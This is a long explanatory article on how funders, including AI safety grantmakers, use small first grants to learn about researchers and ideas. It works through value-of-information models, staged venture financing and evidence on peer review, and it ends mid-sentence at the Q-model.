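# Small research grants as talent scouting and information gathering

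## What small research grants are and why funders use them as tests

Small research grants pay one person or a small team for a short piece of work. They range from a few hundred dollars to somewhat over $100,000, and they often go to people with little or no record in the field. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, many researchers and organisations got their first funding from grants like these.

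One such grant went to Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts and wanted to study AI forecasting and strategy independently. In March 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund that came to work mainly on risks from AI, gave her $30,000. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, wrote in the fund's *April 2019* report that the little of her research he had read looked promising, but that this was not why he recommended her. He added that if she asked for more money in six months, he would want to read much more of her research first.

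She asked for more funding. By November she had worked with researchers Habryka trusted, several people had vouched for her, and she had sent in drafts, one comparing biological evolution with the training of deep learning systems. Habryka (2019) cited all of this when explaining her second grant, for $40,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report lists a third, for $80,401.

The first $30,000 therefore paid for some research on AI forecasting and also gave the fund knowledge about McCaslin that it lacked in March and used in November. The March award was a first grant, meaning a small, short award to a person or idea without much of a track record. The November award was a follow-on grant, which comes later, is usually larger, and depends on how the first went. In this case, the knowledge was a by-product. Habryka's stated reasons in March were that it is cheaper to find a new place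 for someone the field already trusts than to start with a stranger, and that good researchers need an income while they look for the right job.

### Project grants, career-starting grants and fellowships

A one-off project grant pays for a defined piece of work and then ends. BlueDot, a British organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has made 1,362 of these grants for $4.3 million, an average of roughly $3,200. The first 77 came to just over $50,000, and most paid for computing time, typically a few hundred dollars' worth, according to BlueDot's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*. Each grant can now be up to $20,000. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* page, the application takes 15 minutes, applicants get a decision in about five days, and grantees submit a short report within 60 days of finishing the work.

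A career-starting grant pays for a person's time, so that they can study, attempt a first project or change fields. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000 and average about $63,000 across the 84 awarded so far. Recipients work full-time, send weekly updates and meet a BlueDot contact to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, runs a similar programme. The examples in its *Career development and transition funding* include three months to a year of study and exploration, as well as whole degrees. One recipient, Bryce Cai, had three to six months of funding and planned to work through introductory projects in technical AI safety. He dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, and he now works there full-time.

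A fellowship is a fixed-term funded place in a programme, usually with a mentor and a group of peers. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, will run its next one for 12 weeks from January 2027. Fellows will receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Those who show strong research potential can receive an extension, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. MATS says over 80% of fellows receive one, which lasts a further 6 to 12 months.

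The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants of the first two kinds. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing team writes that few others funded AI safety when the fund started, but several funders now run high-volume programmes. The LTFF is now closing, and its parent organisation, EA Funds, is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

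These forms differ in how much they let a funder see, which depends only loosely on the amount of money. BlueDot gets a short report after a Rapid Grant, while a mentor in a MATS fellowship watches someone work for three months. A grant to an individual can fall anywhere between, depending on whether anyone reads the output. For three other $30,000 grants in the spring of 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund said in advance that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, would assess the quality of the work.

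### The reasoning behind a test

A funder starts with a prior belief, an estimate made before seeing any results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 newcomers who apply are strong researchers and the other 90 are ordinary. Suppose also that a strong researcher has a 60% chance of doing a good first project and an ordinary one has a 20% chance. If the funder backs all 100, it can expect 6 good projects from the strong group and 18 from the ordinary group. A good project therefore raises the chance that its author is strong from 10% to 6 in 24, or 25%, and a poor project lowers it to about 5%. Even after a good project, the researcher is still three times as likely to be ordinary as strong.

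Whether such a shift is worth paying for depends on what the funder would do with it. The value of information is the expected gain from having it when making later decisions. For example, a funder might be considering $100,000 for a year of work with an untried method, when a $5,000 pilot would show whether the method runs at all. If a failed pilot would stop the larger grant, the pilot has value as information because it may save most of the $100,000. If the funder has already promised the money, the pilot has no such value because it cannot change the decision, though it may still produce a useful result.

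The value of finding a strong researcher also depends on how unequal research results are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. If nine projects each produce one unit of value and a tenth produces 91, the average is ten, even though most projects produced only one. Funders of early-stage work generally believe their grants follow roughly this pattern. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving predicts that a few successes will account for a disproportionate share of the good its grants do. EA Funds tells donors to the Transformative AI Fund that most grants will return little or nothing, and that occasional large successes will make up for them.

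That picture implies that a funder can accept many disappointing first grants if they lead it to one exceptional person whom it then supports for years. But the picture leaves out luck. If the project worth 91 was a fluke, its author's next project will probably be worth 1, and the funder has found no exceptional person to support. Coefficient Giving says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results, though it gives no figures. It also warns that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and it treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases.

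### What funders give as their reasons

Some funders say explicitly that they use grants as tests. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* lists "Information Value" among its managers' considerations. The managers sometimes fund a project they expect to have little direct effect, because what they learn will help with later grants. The document's example is a small seed grant that keeps an unproven organisation running until the managers can judge whether to invest more. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023), whose team came out of the Long-Term Future Fund, has a similar criterion and adds that the lessons should also help other grantmakers.

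It is hard to tell from outside how much weight funders give to information value in practice. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, assessors give each application a single score between -5 and +5, and a grant passes if the average clears a threshold of around 2.5 to 3. That score combines information value with everything else the assessors consider. EA Funds notes that its managers may not calculate the expected value of every potential grant.

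In 2019 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $150,000 and received $70,000. Habryka was not confident enough to recommend the full amount, but could imagine doing so if Metaculus found a capable full-time leader for the project. In the same round he recommended $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety before a PhD. He wrote that it was probably the grant he felt least sure of, and that its small size made him more comfortable with lighter checks. Another reason to start small is that investigating an applicant takes a fund manager's time, and below a certain sum it may be more efficient to make the grant and see what happens.

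Emergent Ventures uses small grants to find talented people. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, launched it in 2018 with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, to help people test and advance ambitious ideas for social change. Its director, the economist Tyler Cowen, spoke at the launch of "finding and taking chances on risk-taking, talented people." He later said that smaller grants for early-stage projects were very much a priority. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort* (2026) lists a 14-year-old in Ontario working on "quantum" and a 15-year-old in Sydney. Nobody that young has much of a professional record to examine, so such an award is largely a bet on the person.

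Cowen, however, promised no second stage in his launch statement. He did say "We hope to learn from them," but in context this sounds more like an exchange of ideas than a trial for a larger grant. Talent scouting of this sort can still inform later decisions, including those of other funders. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave the writer Jason Crawford $25,000 in November 2019, Habryka mentioned Crawford's earlier Emergent Ventures grant while saying that many people he respected had noticed Crawford's work.

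### Knowledge about the person, the idea and the area

Funders can learn about the person they back, about that person's idea, or about an area of work they do not yet understand. Habryka separated the first two when he explained a $30,000 grant that Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student, received in spring 2019. Turner was working on impact measures, which are ways to make an AI system pursue its goal without large side effects on the world. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but he admired how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed a series of mathematics textbooks in public, attacked open problems before he had finished preparing, and asked for criticism early. Habryka presented the grant as an endorsement of that process and asked readers not to take it as an endorsement of the research direction. He also said he would probably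 not have recommended the grant, or at least not one as large, if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about the idea.

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the claim that very different minds will settle on many of the same high-level concepts. The fund had given him a first grant of $30,000 in 2019, and its managers now had few doubts about him. Four of the six gave his application the highest possible score, and the fund credited him with a large body of work that had influenced leading researchers. The new grant paid for work to find out whether the hypothesis was true, which was still an open question.

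Robert Miles makes videos that explain AI safety to the public. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, its team was the first to fund them, while still at the Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The team wanted to know whether the approach could work. The videos went on to reach hundreds of thousands of people, and the team kept funding them. This account dates from 2023, after the videos had succeeded, so hindsight may have made the motive seem clearer than it was. But even if Miles had never applied again, the result would have helped the team judge any later application to explain AI safety on video.

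Each kind of knowledge leads to a different follow-on grant. If the researcher proved good, the funder can support them on another topic. If the idea proved good, someone else could carry it forward. If the area looks promising, the funder may want to invite applications from researchers it doesn't know. But a single project tests all three at once. If Turner's year had produced nothing, the fund could not easily have told whether the researcher was weak or was capable but had a poor idea, and those two explanations call for opposite decisions about the next $30,000.

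### When knowledge must carry the grant

A small grant competes with the funder's other uses for the money. The return per dollar of the best alternative is the funding bar, which Coefficient Giving describes as the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. Suppose an established research group would produce a dollar's worth of good research with each additional dollar, while a newcomer's $30,000 project is expected to produce 70 cents' worth per dollar. A funder using a project-only model, which values a grant solely by the results of the project it pays for, would reject the newcomer. The grant would be justified only if what the funder learns is worth at least the $9,000 shortfall.

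What a funder learns from a grant can sometimes justify making it when the project alone would not. But funders learn something from nearly every grant, so this argument could excuse almost any weak project unless the funder can name a later decision that the result might change and estimate how much better that decision would be.

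## What is missed by counting only the project's own results

If a funder can name the later decision a grant might change, it can also estimate the value of that change. The funder needs to know roughly how much applicants differ, how well a first project distinguishes good applicants from the rest, what the money would achieve elsewhere, and how large the next grant would be.

### Two models of a first grant

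Under the project-only model, a funder compares the project's expected output with the funding bar and counts nothing that happens after the project ends.

The two-stage model also covers the decision that follows. The funder makes a first grant, looks at the result, and makes a follow-on grant only if the result was good enough. The value of the first grant is then:

*output of the first project − what its money would have produced at the bar + chance of passing × gain from the follow-on grant*

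The gain from the follow-on grant is what it produces beyond what the same money would have produced in a grant that just met the funder's bar. Without the last term, the formula is the project-only model. The last term equals the value of information when the funder would have refused the larger grant to an untested person. If the funder would have made the larger grant anyway, a test can help only by saving the money that would have gone to people who fail it.

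### A worked example

Suppose one applicant in ten is strong and produces 10 units of research output for every $100,000. The other nine are ordinary and each produce 0.5 units for the same amount. The funding bar is 2 units per $100,000. These numbers are invented, and the unit can be any size as long as it is the same for every grant.

The funder cannot tell strong applicants from ordinary ones, so it expects 1.45 units per $100,000 from anyone who applies, which is below the bar. Under the project-only model, it therefore rejects everyone, including the people who would have produced five times the bar.

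If the funder offers a $20,000 first grant as a test, it expects 0.29 units from the project. The same $20,000 would have produced 0.40 units at the bar, so each test loses 0.11 units. Strong people pass 70% of the time and ordinary people 10%. Out of 100 applicants, 7 strong and 9 ordinary ones pass. Someone who passes therefore has a 44% chance (7 in 16) of being strong, and the funder can expect 4.66 units per $100,000 from them. Someone who fails has a less than 4% chance of being strong, and the expected output falls to 0.84 units per $100,000.

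The funder gives each of the 16 who passed a follow-on grant of $200,000. The 7 strong researchers produce 20 units each and the 9 ordinary ones produce 1 unit each, for a total of 149. The same $3.2 million would have produced 64 units at the bar. The gain is 85 units from 100 tests, so the information from each test is worth 0.85 units. The test itself loses 0.11 units, so the first grant is worth a net 0.74 units, which is what $37,000 would produce at the bar. The funder could spend up to that much judging each applicant's work and still break even.

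*Value of Information*, a paper on the design of studies, calls this difference between the value of new data and its cost the "expected net benefit of sampling." Its formulas require the funder to put benefits and costs on the same scale. That is the hard part for research, and this section assumes that such a scale exists.

A perfect test would pass all 10 strong applicants and nobody else. Its information would be worth 1.6 units per applicant, which is the most any test's information could be worth. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this upper limit to simplify decisions in clinical trials. If perfect information would not be worth the cost of continuing, researchers can stop the trial without calculating the value of imperfect information. A grantmaker could do the same check before guessing at any pass rates.

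### How the answer moves with the assumptions

| Change to the example | Value of information | Net value of the first grant |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| The test makes no errors | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| 30% of ordinary applicants pass | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 42% of ordinary applicants pass | 0 | −0.11 |
| The follow-on grant is $50,000 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| The follow-on grant is $26,000 | 0.11 | 0 |
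| Only 5% of applicants are strong | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The result is very sensitive to false positives, meaning ordinary researchers who pass. A $200,000 grant to an ordinary researcher wastes only 3 units, while missing a strong one forgoes 16, but ordinary applicants outnumber strong ones nine to one. If 30% of the ordinary applicants pass, the 7 strong researchers who pass are joined in the second round by 27 ordinary ones. Once the false-positive rate exceeds about 41%, people who pass are expected to produce less than the bar. The funder should then ignore who passed, which makes the information worth zero rather than less than zero.

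The follow-on grant also has to be large enough. Each $100,000 of follow-on funding adds 0.425 units to the value of the test, so the test breaks even at a follow-on grant of about $26,000. A funder whose second grants are the same size as its first, $20,000 here, would not recover the loss unless another funder funded the people it had found.

A test is also worth little when its result wouldn't change the funder's decision. If half of all applicants were strong, someone who failed would still have a 25% chance of being strong and an expected output of 2.9 units per $100,000, so the funder would make the follow-on grant anyway. First grants would be good value, but only for the research they pay for, and a project-only model would value them correctly. If fewer than about 3% were strong, even an applicant who passed would fall below the bar. With these pass rates, information has value only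 when the share of strong applicants is between roughly 3% and 36%.

### Identical results with nothing to learn

The example assumes that some people are better than others and stay better. Suppose instead that all applicants are equally able, and that one project in ten turns out well by luck. A lucky project produces 10 units per $100,000 and passes 70% of the time, while an unlucky one produces 0.5 units and passes 10% of the time. When the same person starts another project, its chance of turning out well is again one in ten.

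A funder looking back on 100 first grants in this world would see the same results as before. About 16 people pass, the average output is 1.45 units per $100,000, and a few large successes make up most of the total. But the 16 who passed and the 84 who failed will both average 1.45 units per $100,000 on their next projects. No follow-on grant therefore clears the bar, the information is worth nothing, and each first grant loses 0.11 units. A funder that mistakes the lucky people for talented ones and gives them $200,000 each loses another 0.18 units per first grant.

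More first grants would not help the funder tell the two worlds apart. Ten thousand of them would show the distribution of results precisely, but not whether the same people would succeed again. To find that out, someone has to compare at least two results from the same person, or find another measure that tracks whatever carries over from one project to the next. Coefficient Giving's prediction that a few grants will do a disproportionate share of the good is equally consistent with both worlds. Its separate claim that past performance predicts future results does bear on the value of a test.

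Reality presumably lies between these extremes. Suppose a person's level carries over to the next project with some probability and is otherwise redrawn at random. The information has no value until that probability passes 17%. The test breaks even at about 28%, and at 50% the information is worth 0.34 units. So a funder can be right that talent exists and still lose money looking for it this way. How far research results carry over from one project to the next has to be measured.

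### When the idea carries over

The same reasoning applies to ideas. Suppose the applicants are interchangeable, but one method in ten works and produces 10 units per $100,000 for whoever uses it. The test is again worth 0.85 units if the follow-on money pays for work using the method, even if somebody else runs the project, but it is worth nothing if the money goes to the original researcher for something unrelated.

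Testing an idea can be more valuable than testing a researcher, because several teams can adopt a method that works, while one researcher can use only so much money. If four teams could each use $200,000 as productively as the first, the information would be worth 3.4 units instead of 0.85. It would also remain useful if the person who ran the test left.

A funder can also learn from a test about ideas it has not tested. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a tutorial on choosing which experiment to run next, gives an example of three designs whose estimated performance is 20, 16 and 22. The experimenter tests the design rated 22 and observes only 19. Because the measurement is noisy, the estimate for that design falls only to 20.1. The estimates for the other two also fall, to 19.6 and 15.5, because the designs resemble one another.

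The tested design is still the best of the three, so this result doesn't change which one to choose. But its lead has shrunk from 2 points to half a point, and another test might now reverse the order. The calculation requires an estimate of how similar the designs are. In the tutorial's example of catalysts for making carbon nanotubes, where catalysts containing the same metal tend to perform alike, a scientist supplied this estimate by judgement. A grantmaker who wants to draw lessons about a whole area from one project has to make a similar judgement about which projects depend on the same assumption.

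### A general formula

Real applicants do not come in two types. If their persistent quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and luck does too, the value of the information has a compact form:

*Value of information = K × s × f(z), where f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z) and z = −|μ − b| / s*

- *K* is the size of the follow-on grant, counted in hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- *μ* is the output per $100,000 that the funder expects from an untested applicant.
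- *b* is the funding bar, in the same units.
- *s* is how far the funder expects the test to move its estimate, up or down. It equals τ√r, where *τ* is the standard deviation of persistent quality among applicants and *r* is the reliability of the result, meaning the share of the variation in observed results that comes from persistent quality and not from luck.
- *z* is the distance between the funder's present estimate and the bar, measured in multiples of *s* and written as a negative number.
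- *φ(z)* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ(z)* is the share of the curve's area to the left of *z*.

After the test, the funder has a new estimate, *m*. It makes the follow-on grant if *m* is above the bar, gaining *m − b* per $100,000, and otherwise gains nothing. Before the test, *m* is normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, so the funder's expected gain is the average of *m − b* with negative values replaced by zero. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace this calculation to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. For a normal quantity with mean *a* and standard deviation *s*, the average is *a*Φ(*a*/*s*) + *s*φ(*a*/*s*). Setting *a* to *μ − b* and subtracting what the funder would have gained without a test gives the formula above.

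If results are pure luck, *r* is zero, the estimate doesn't change, and the information has no value. Otherwise, the value is proportional to the size of the follow-on grant and is highest when the untested applicant is exactly at the bar, where the funder is most undecided.

The worked example provides a rough check on the formula. In it, *μ* is 1.45, *b* and *K* are both 2, and the pass-or-fail result gives an *s* of about 1.4 units. The formula gives 0.65, while the true figure is 0.85. The gap comes from the shape of the distribution. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the example's applicants would put about three in ten of them below zero output, and far fewer at 10 units than the example has.

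Lee and colleagues warn that the method can mislead when the assumption of a normal distribution fails. It worked well in their case study, a trial that compared three inhaler treatments in 449 patients with a chronic lung disease. Their formula for three options gave a value of perfect information of $1,019, close to the $976 they got by repeatedly resampling the trial data. But they were estimating averages over many patients, which tend towards a normal distribution however the individual patients vary. A funder considering one researcher has no such average to rely on, and if research quality is heavy-tailed, the funder would do better to simulate the decision with a more realistic distribution.

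### The option to abandon

Economists who study start-ups have used the same logic to explain why investors pay in stages. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a venture that costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. Its expected payoff is $10 million, less than it costs, so an investor who had to pay everything at once would refuse.

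The investor could instead buy an experiment first. One time in ten, the result is good and the venture's chance of success rises to 10%. Otherwise it falls to zero, so the overall chance is still 1%. The investor funds the venture only after a good result, paying $11 million for something worth $100 million on average, a gain of $89 million. A one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth $8.9 million, so the investor should pay up to that much for the experiment, even though the venture was not worth funding outright.

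In general, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that the experiment is worth running when

*pV − X < p<sub>E</sub>(p<sub>G</sub>V − X) + (1 − p<sub>E</sub>) × max(p<sub>B</sub>V − X, 0) − Y*

Here *V* is the value of success, *X* the cost of the full project, *Y* the cost of the experiment and *p* the chance of success before any test. The chance of good news is *p<sub>E</sub>*, and the chance of success is *p<sub>G</sub>* after good news and *p<sub>B</sub>* after bad. The "max" represents the option to abandon the project after bad news, when the investor gets the larger of its expected profit and zero. If the project would be profitable even after bad news, the investor never uses the option and the experiment is a waste of money.

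Their measure of how much an experiment reveals is the gap between the project's value after good news and its value after bad news, *Vp<sub>G</sub> − Vp<sub>B</sub>*. A project can be very risky even when this gap is small. A project with a small chance of huge success is therefore not automatically a good candidate for a small grant, because the early work may provide almost no information about whether it will succeed.

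Cheaper tests make larger projects possible. In an example from Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, cutting the cost of the experiment from $8.9 million to $5.5 million lets the second stage cost as much as $45 million instead of $11 million. They also describe their earlier study with Michael Ewens, which compared venture capital investments before and after Amazon's cloud computing made some kinds of internet business cheap to launch. In the industries that benefited, investors began backing younger founders and fewer people who had started companies before, as one would expect if they had previously avoided unproven people because finding out about them cost too much.

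The start-up example fits small research grants closely but imperfectly. A start-up's early results and its final success concern the same product, so it is natural to assume that one predicts the other. But a researcher's follow-on grant may pay for an entirely different project, so a research funder can't simply assume the size of *p<sub>G</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>*, as the start-up example does, and it remains an open question.

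*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. At one successful firm, the scores that partners gave start-ups when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. Kerr and colleagues describe a venture capital firm as a portfolio of tests and conclude that even experienced investors cannot pick the winners in advance. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show how much an investor learns in the first year, since returns would be just as uneven if each company's outcome stayed unpredictable until the end.

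Staging also depends on later money being available. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call the danger that it won't be available "financing risk", and point out that it has the same effect as a less informative experiment. In the research example, a 50% chance that nobody can pay for the follow-on grant would halve the value of the information to about 0.43 units. The test would still break even with only a 13% chance of follow-on money.

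### What snapshots of entrepreneurs' earnings leave out

People who start businesses face the same kind of choice, and economists can follow their earnings for decades. Earlier studies had found that entrepreneurs earn less and bear more risk than similar employees, which made it puzzling that anyone would become one. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argued that those studies mismeasured the return because they left out the option to stop.

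A snapshot compares the earnings of people running a business in a given year with those of people who have a job. Someone who tries a business, earns little for two years and goes back to employment is counted as a badly paid entrepreneur during those two years, and their later salary is counted with the employees'. But a person deciding whether to start a business cares about their whole career, including the option to leave if the business goes badly and stay if it goes well.

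In *Entrepreneurial Experimentation and Duration*, Chen, Miao and Wang use the same American survey as Manso, which has followed people born between 1957 and 1964. Employees earned an average of $44,309 a year, and the self-employed earned $36,522. The self-employed average combines 1,708 businesses that their owners abandoned, which had paid an average of $30,424, with 601 that were still running at the last survey, which had paid $53,854. More than half of the owners who gave up did so within two years, so they did not stay on the low income for long.

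According to Chen and colleagues, Manso identified two errors in the snapshot. It leaves out what people earn after they quit, which makes trying look worse than it is, and it gives too much weight to the people who survive in business, which makes trying look better. Manso found that following people over time made entrepreneurship look more attractive than earlier research had. Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?* reports from his working paper that successful entrepreneurs earned about 10% more than comparable employees, and that people who had ever been self-employed had slightly higher lifetime earnings than people who never had.

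Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, estimated the value of being able to leave self-employment. They fitted a model of career choices to data on nearly 7,000 American men. The average 30-year-old could expect to earn 6.6% less after tax than in paid work if he had to remain self-employed for life, but 0.8% more if he chose self-employment next year and could switch back whenever he liked. The option to switch back accounts for the difference of about seven percentage points.

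Learning about one's own ability also seems necessary to explain how people move in and out of self-employment. In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2023) used tax records covering 65 million Americans and found that people who were self-employed for at least twelve of sixteen years earned considerably more than similar employees. Their model of young business owners could reproduce five-year spells of self-employment followed by a return to a job only if the owners were uncertain of their ability and learned about it gradually.

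However, starting a business and then returning to a job can lower a person's later earnings. Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson (2022), in *The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship*, followed 16,542 Belgians who had run a business and then taken a job with a new employer. Five years later, they were earning 27% less than similar people who had never left employment. About 60% of the gap came from shorter hours, which the study attributes to choice. The other 40% came from lower pay rates, which it attributes to employers treating a failed business as a bad sign. Gyetvai and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Human Capital Specificity in Entrepreneurship*, found more mixed results in Portugal. Returning entrepreneurs earned 3.7% more on average than comparable people who had never left, but those who had been on a higher wage path before leaving earned 6.1% less.

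That last result has a worrying parallel in research grants. Entrepreneurs decide for themselves when to stop, but with a grant the funder usually decides, and the researcher bears much of the harm. In the worked example, 84 of every 100 people fail the test. If each of them lost something worth $44,000 at the funding bar, perhaps a year in another career, the net gain of 0.74 units would disappear. If the Portuguese pattern carries over, the setback would be worst for people with good alternatives, who are often the people a funder would most like to attract.

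### Counting later results as returns

An economist might object that the project-only model is a straw man. A careful funder could count everything that follows from a grant as its return, including work done on later grants, and would then need no separate term for information. The objection is right about the accounting. The two-stage model is one way to count those returns, and a complete forecast of them should give the same answer.

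Counting later results without their cost overstates the return on first grants. In the worked example, 100 first grants and 16 follow-on grants produce 178 units in total. Dividing by the $2 million spent on first grants gives 8.9 units per $100,000, more than four times the bar. Dividing by the full $5.2 million spent on both gives 3.4, which is the fair figure to compare with the funder's other options.

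The inflated figure also hides whether success came from talent or luck. Suppose success is pure luck and the funder makes the follow-on grants anyway. Both the first and follow-on grants then return 1.45 units per $100,000, which is below the bar. But if the funder credits all the output to the first grants, their apparent return is 3.8 units per $100,000, well above the bar, and the funder could run a losing programme for years without noticing.

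Tegan McCaslin's grants from the Long-Term Future Fund show how easily this could happen. Her first award, of $30,000, led to two larger ones, bringing the total to $150,401. Anyone who credited the first award with everything she produced under all three would be counting work that cost about five times as much as that award. Some of the work might also have happened without the first award, if another funder had found her or she had joined a research group.

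A broadly defined return also depends on how the funder awards follow-on grants. If the funder gave $200,000 to all 100 people in the example, pass or fail, the average over all the money would be 1.45 units per $100,000 again. With the same people and the same first projects, refusing follow-on grants to 84 of them lifts the return above the bar. So a funder can use a historical return, however well measured, to judge its next first grant only if it plans to be as selective as before. If it does use such figures and has properly deducted the later costs, adding a bonus for information would count the same benefit twice.

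### Heavy tails and infinite means

A funder might answer a pessimistic estimate by pointing to the chance of a rare, enormous success. How much this chance changes the estimate depends on how heavy-tailed the distribution of results is. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a result larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>. The lower α is, the more of the total comes from extreme results.

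With α at 1.1 and a mean of 1.45 units, the median grant produces 0.25 units. The best 1% of grants account for about two-thirds of the expected total, and the best 0.1% for more than half. A funder with a few dozen grants will usually see an average well below 1.45 and cannot tell from its own record whether the true mean is above or below the bar. This does not favour tests in particular, because the extreme results may come from lucky projects rather than exceptional people.

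If the tail exponent is 1 or below, the mean is infinite and the comparison no longer works. The expected value of any grant with such a tail exceeds any finite threshold, so a funder using the project-only model would already accept it, and the objection that the model undervalues first grants no longer applies. A test would not help, because someone who failed it would still have infinite expected output unless failure ruled out the tail entirely. If the funder's other uses of the money also have such tails, the funder cannot choose between them by expected value, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

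No research project can produce unlimited value, so there is a ceiling on results. With α equal to 1, however, each tenfold increase in the assumed ceiling adds 2.3 times the smallest possible result to the mean. A funder that raises the assumed ceiling from a thousand to a million times the smallest result raises the estimated mean by nearly 90%, and records of past grants are unlikely to show which ceiling is right.

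## How much a first project reveals about a researcher

A first project is worth paying for as a test only to the extent that it reveals something about the researcher that the application did not. If applications reliably showed who was strong, a funder could make the larger grant without a test.

### Selecting on paper

Funders can judge applicants by their past work and by reviewers' opinions of the proposal. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2007), in *Past performance as predictor of successful grant applications*, compared both measures with 1,186 decisions by the Dutch research council for the social sciences, which funded 275 of the applications. The council could tell poor applicants from good ones, but it could not tell which of the good ones were very good. The recent papers of funded applicants had drawn 36 citations on average, against 16 for everyone else, but the gap came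 from the many rejected applicants with few citations or none. The most-cited rejected applicants, in a group about as large as the funded one, averaged 48 citations. The best-reviewed rejected proposals also had about the same referee scores as the funded ones.

That study covers only who won grants. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2009), in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, followed the psychologists and economists for three years after they applied, measuring results with the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. On their new papers, funded psychologists averaged 3.1 and rejected ones 2.4, but the best-cited rejected applicants averaged 3.5. Most of these later differences were small enough to be due to chance. In two European fellowship schemes for molecular biologists, the committees chose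 better on average, but 29% to 56% of the people they chose later did no better than a typical rejected applicant.

The most-cited of the rejected psychologists were ahead before they applied and stayed slightly ahead afterwards, which suggests that funders can learn something from an applicant's past results. But a newcomer has no such record, so the funder has to rely on the proposal.

Reviewers' scores for proposals only weakly predict a project's results. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reviews the evidence and reports either no relation or a weak one between panel rankings and later citations. In data on 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. *NIH peer review percentile scores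 are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that scored in the best fifth, where the NIH makes most of its difficult choices. Within that group, the scores barely distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. In a random pair with one of each, the productive grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

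Figures like these understate how well reviewers judge proposals. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that outcomes can be measured only for funded projects, whose scores are all close together. The few projects that the NIH funds despite worse scores are not a random sample either, and officials often negotiate changes to a project after the review. Even if scores are useless for ranking funded projects, they could still be good for screening out bad proposals.

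Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided part of this problem by studying 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected, since rejected papers can still attract citations. Picking the papers with the highest average review scores gave better-cited work than a lottery. It also beat a rule that favoured papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, by 7.75 percentile points when the number of papers picked was 10% of the number accepted. Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Still, the reviewers were judging finished work, as a funder can after a first grant.

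Studies of people starting research careers support this. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, looked back at 280 students who had started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina. Students who later published a lot had about the same test scores, grades and months of research experience as students who published nothing. Half-hour interviews with faculty didn't predict publications either. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, found much the same for admission test scores at Vanderbilt University.

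Recommenders' ratings did predict publications at North Carolina. Most recommenders had supervised the applicant's earlier research. On a scale where 1 is best, students who later wrote three or more first-author papers averaged 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who were only minor co-authors. The gap between the first group and students who published nothing was smaller and could have been due to chance. The university had already rejected most applicants, so its data have the same problem as the NIH's. But the result suggests that watching someone do research reveals things that grades and a short conversation do not.

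### The Q-model

A funder that has watched one project still has to decide how much of the result was luck. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, estimated this from the careers of more than a million scientists, along with film-makers, musicians and authors. They used the Q-model, which treats the impact of each work as a product:

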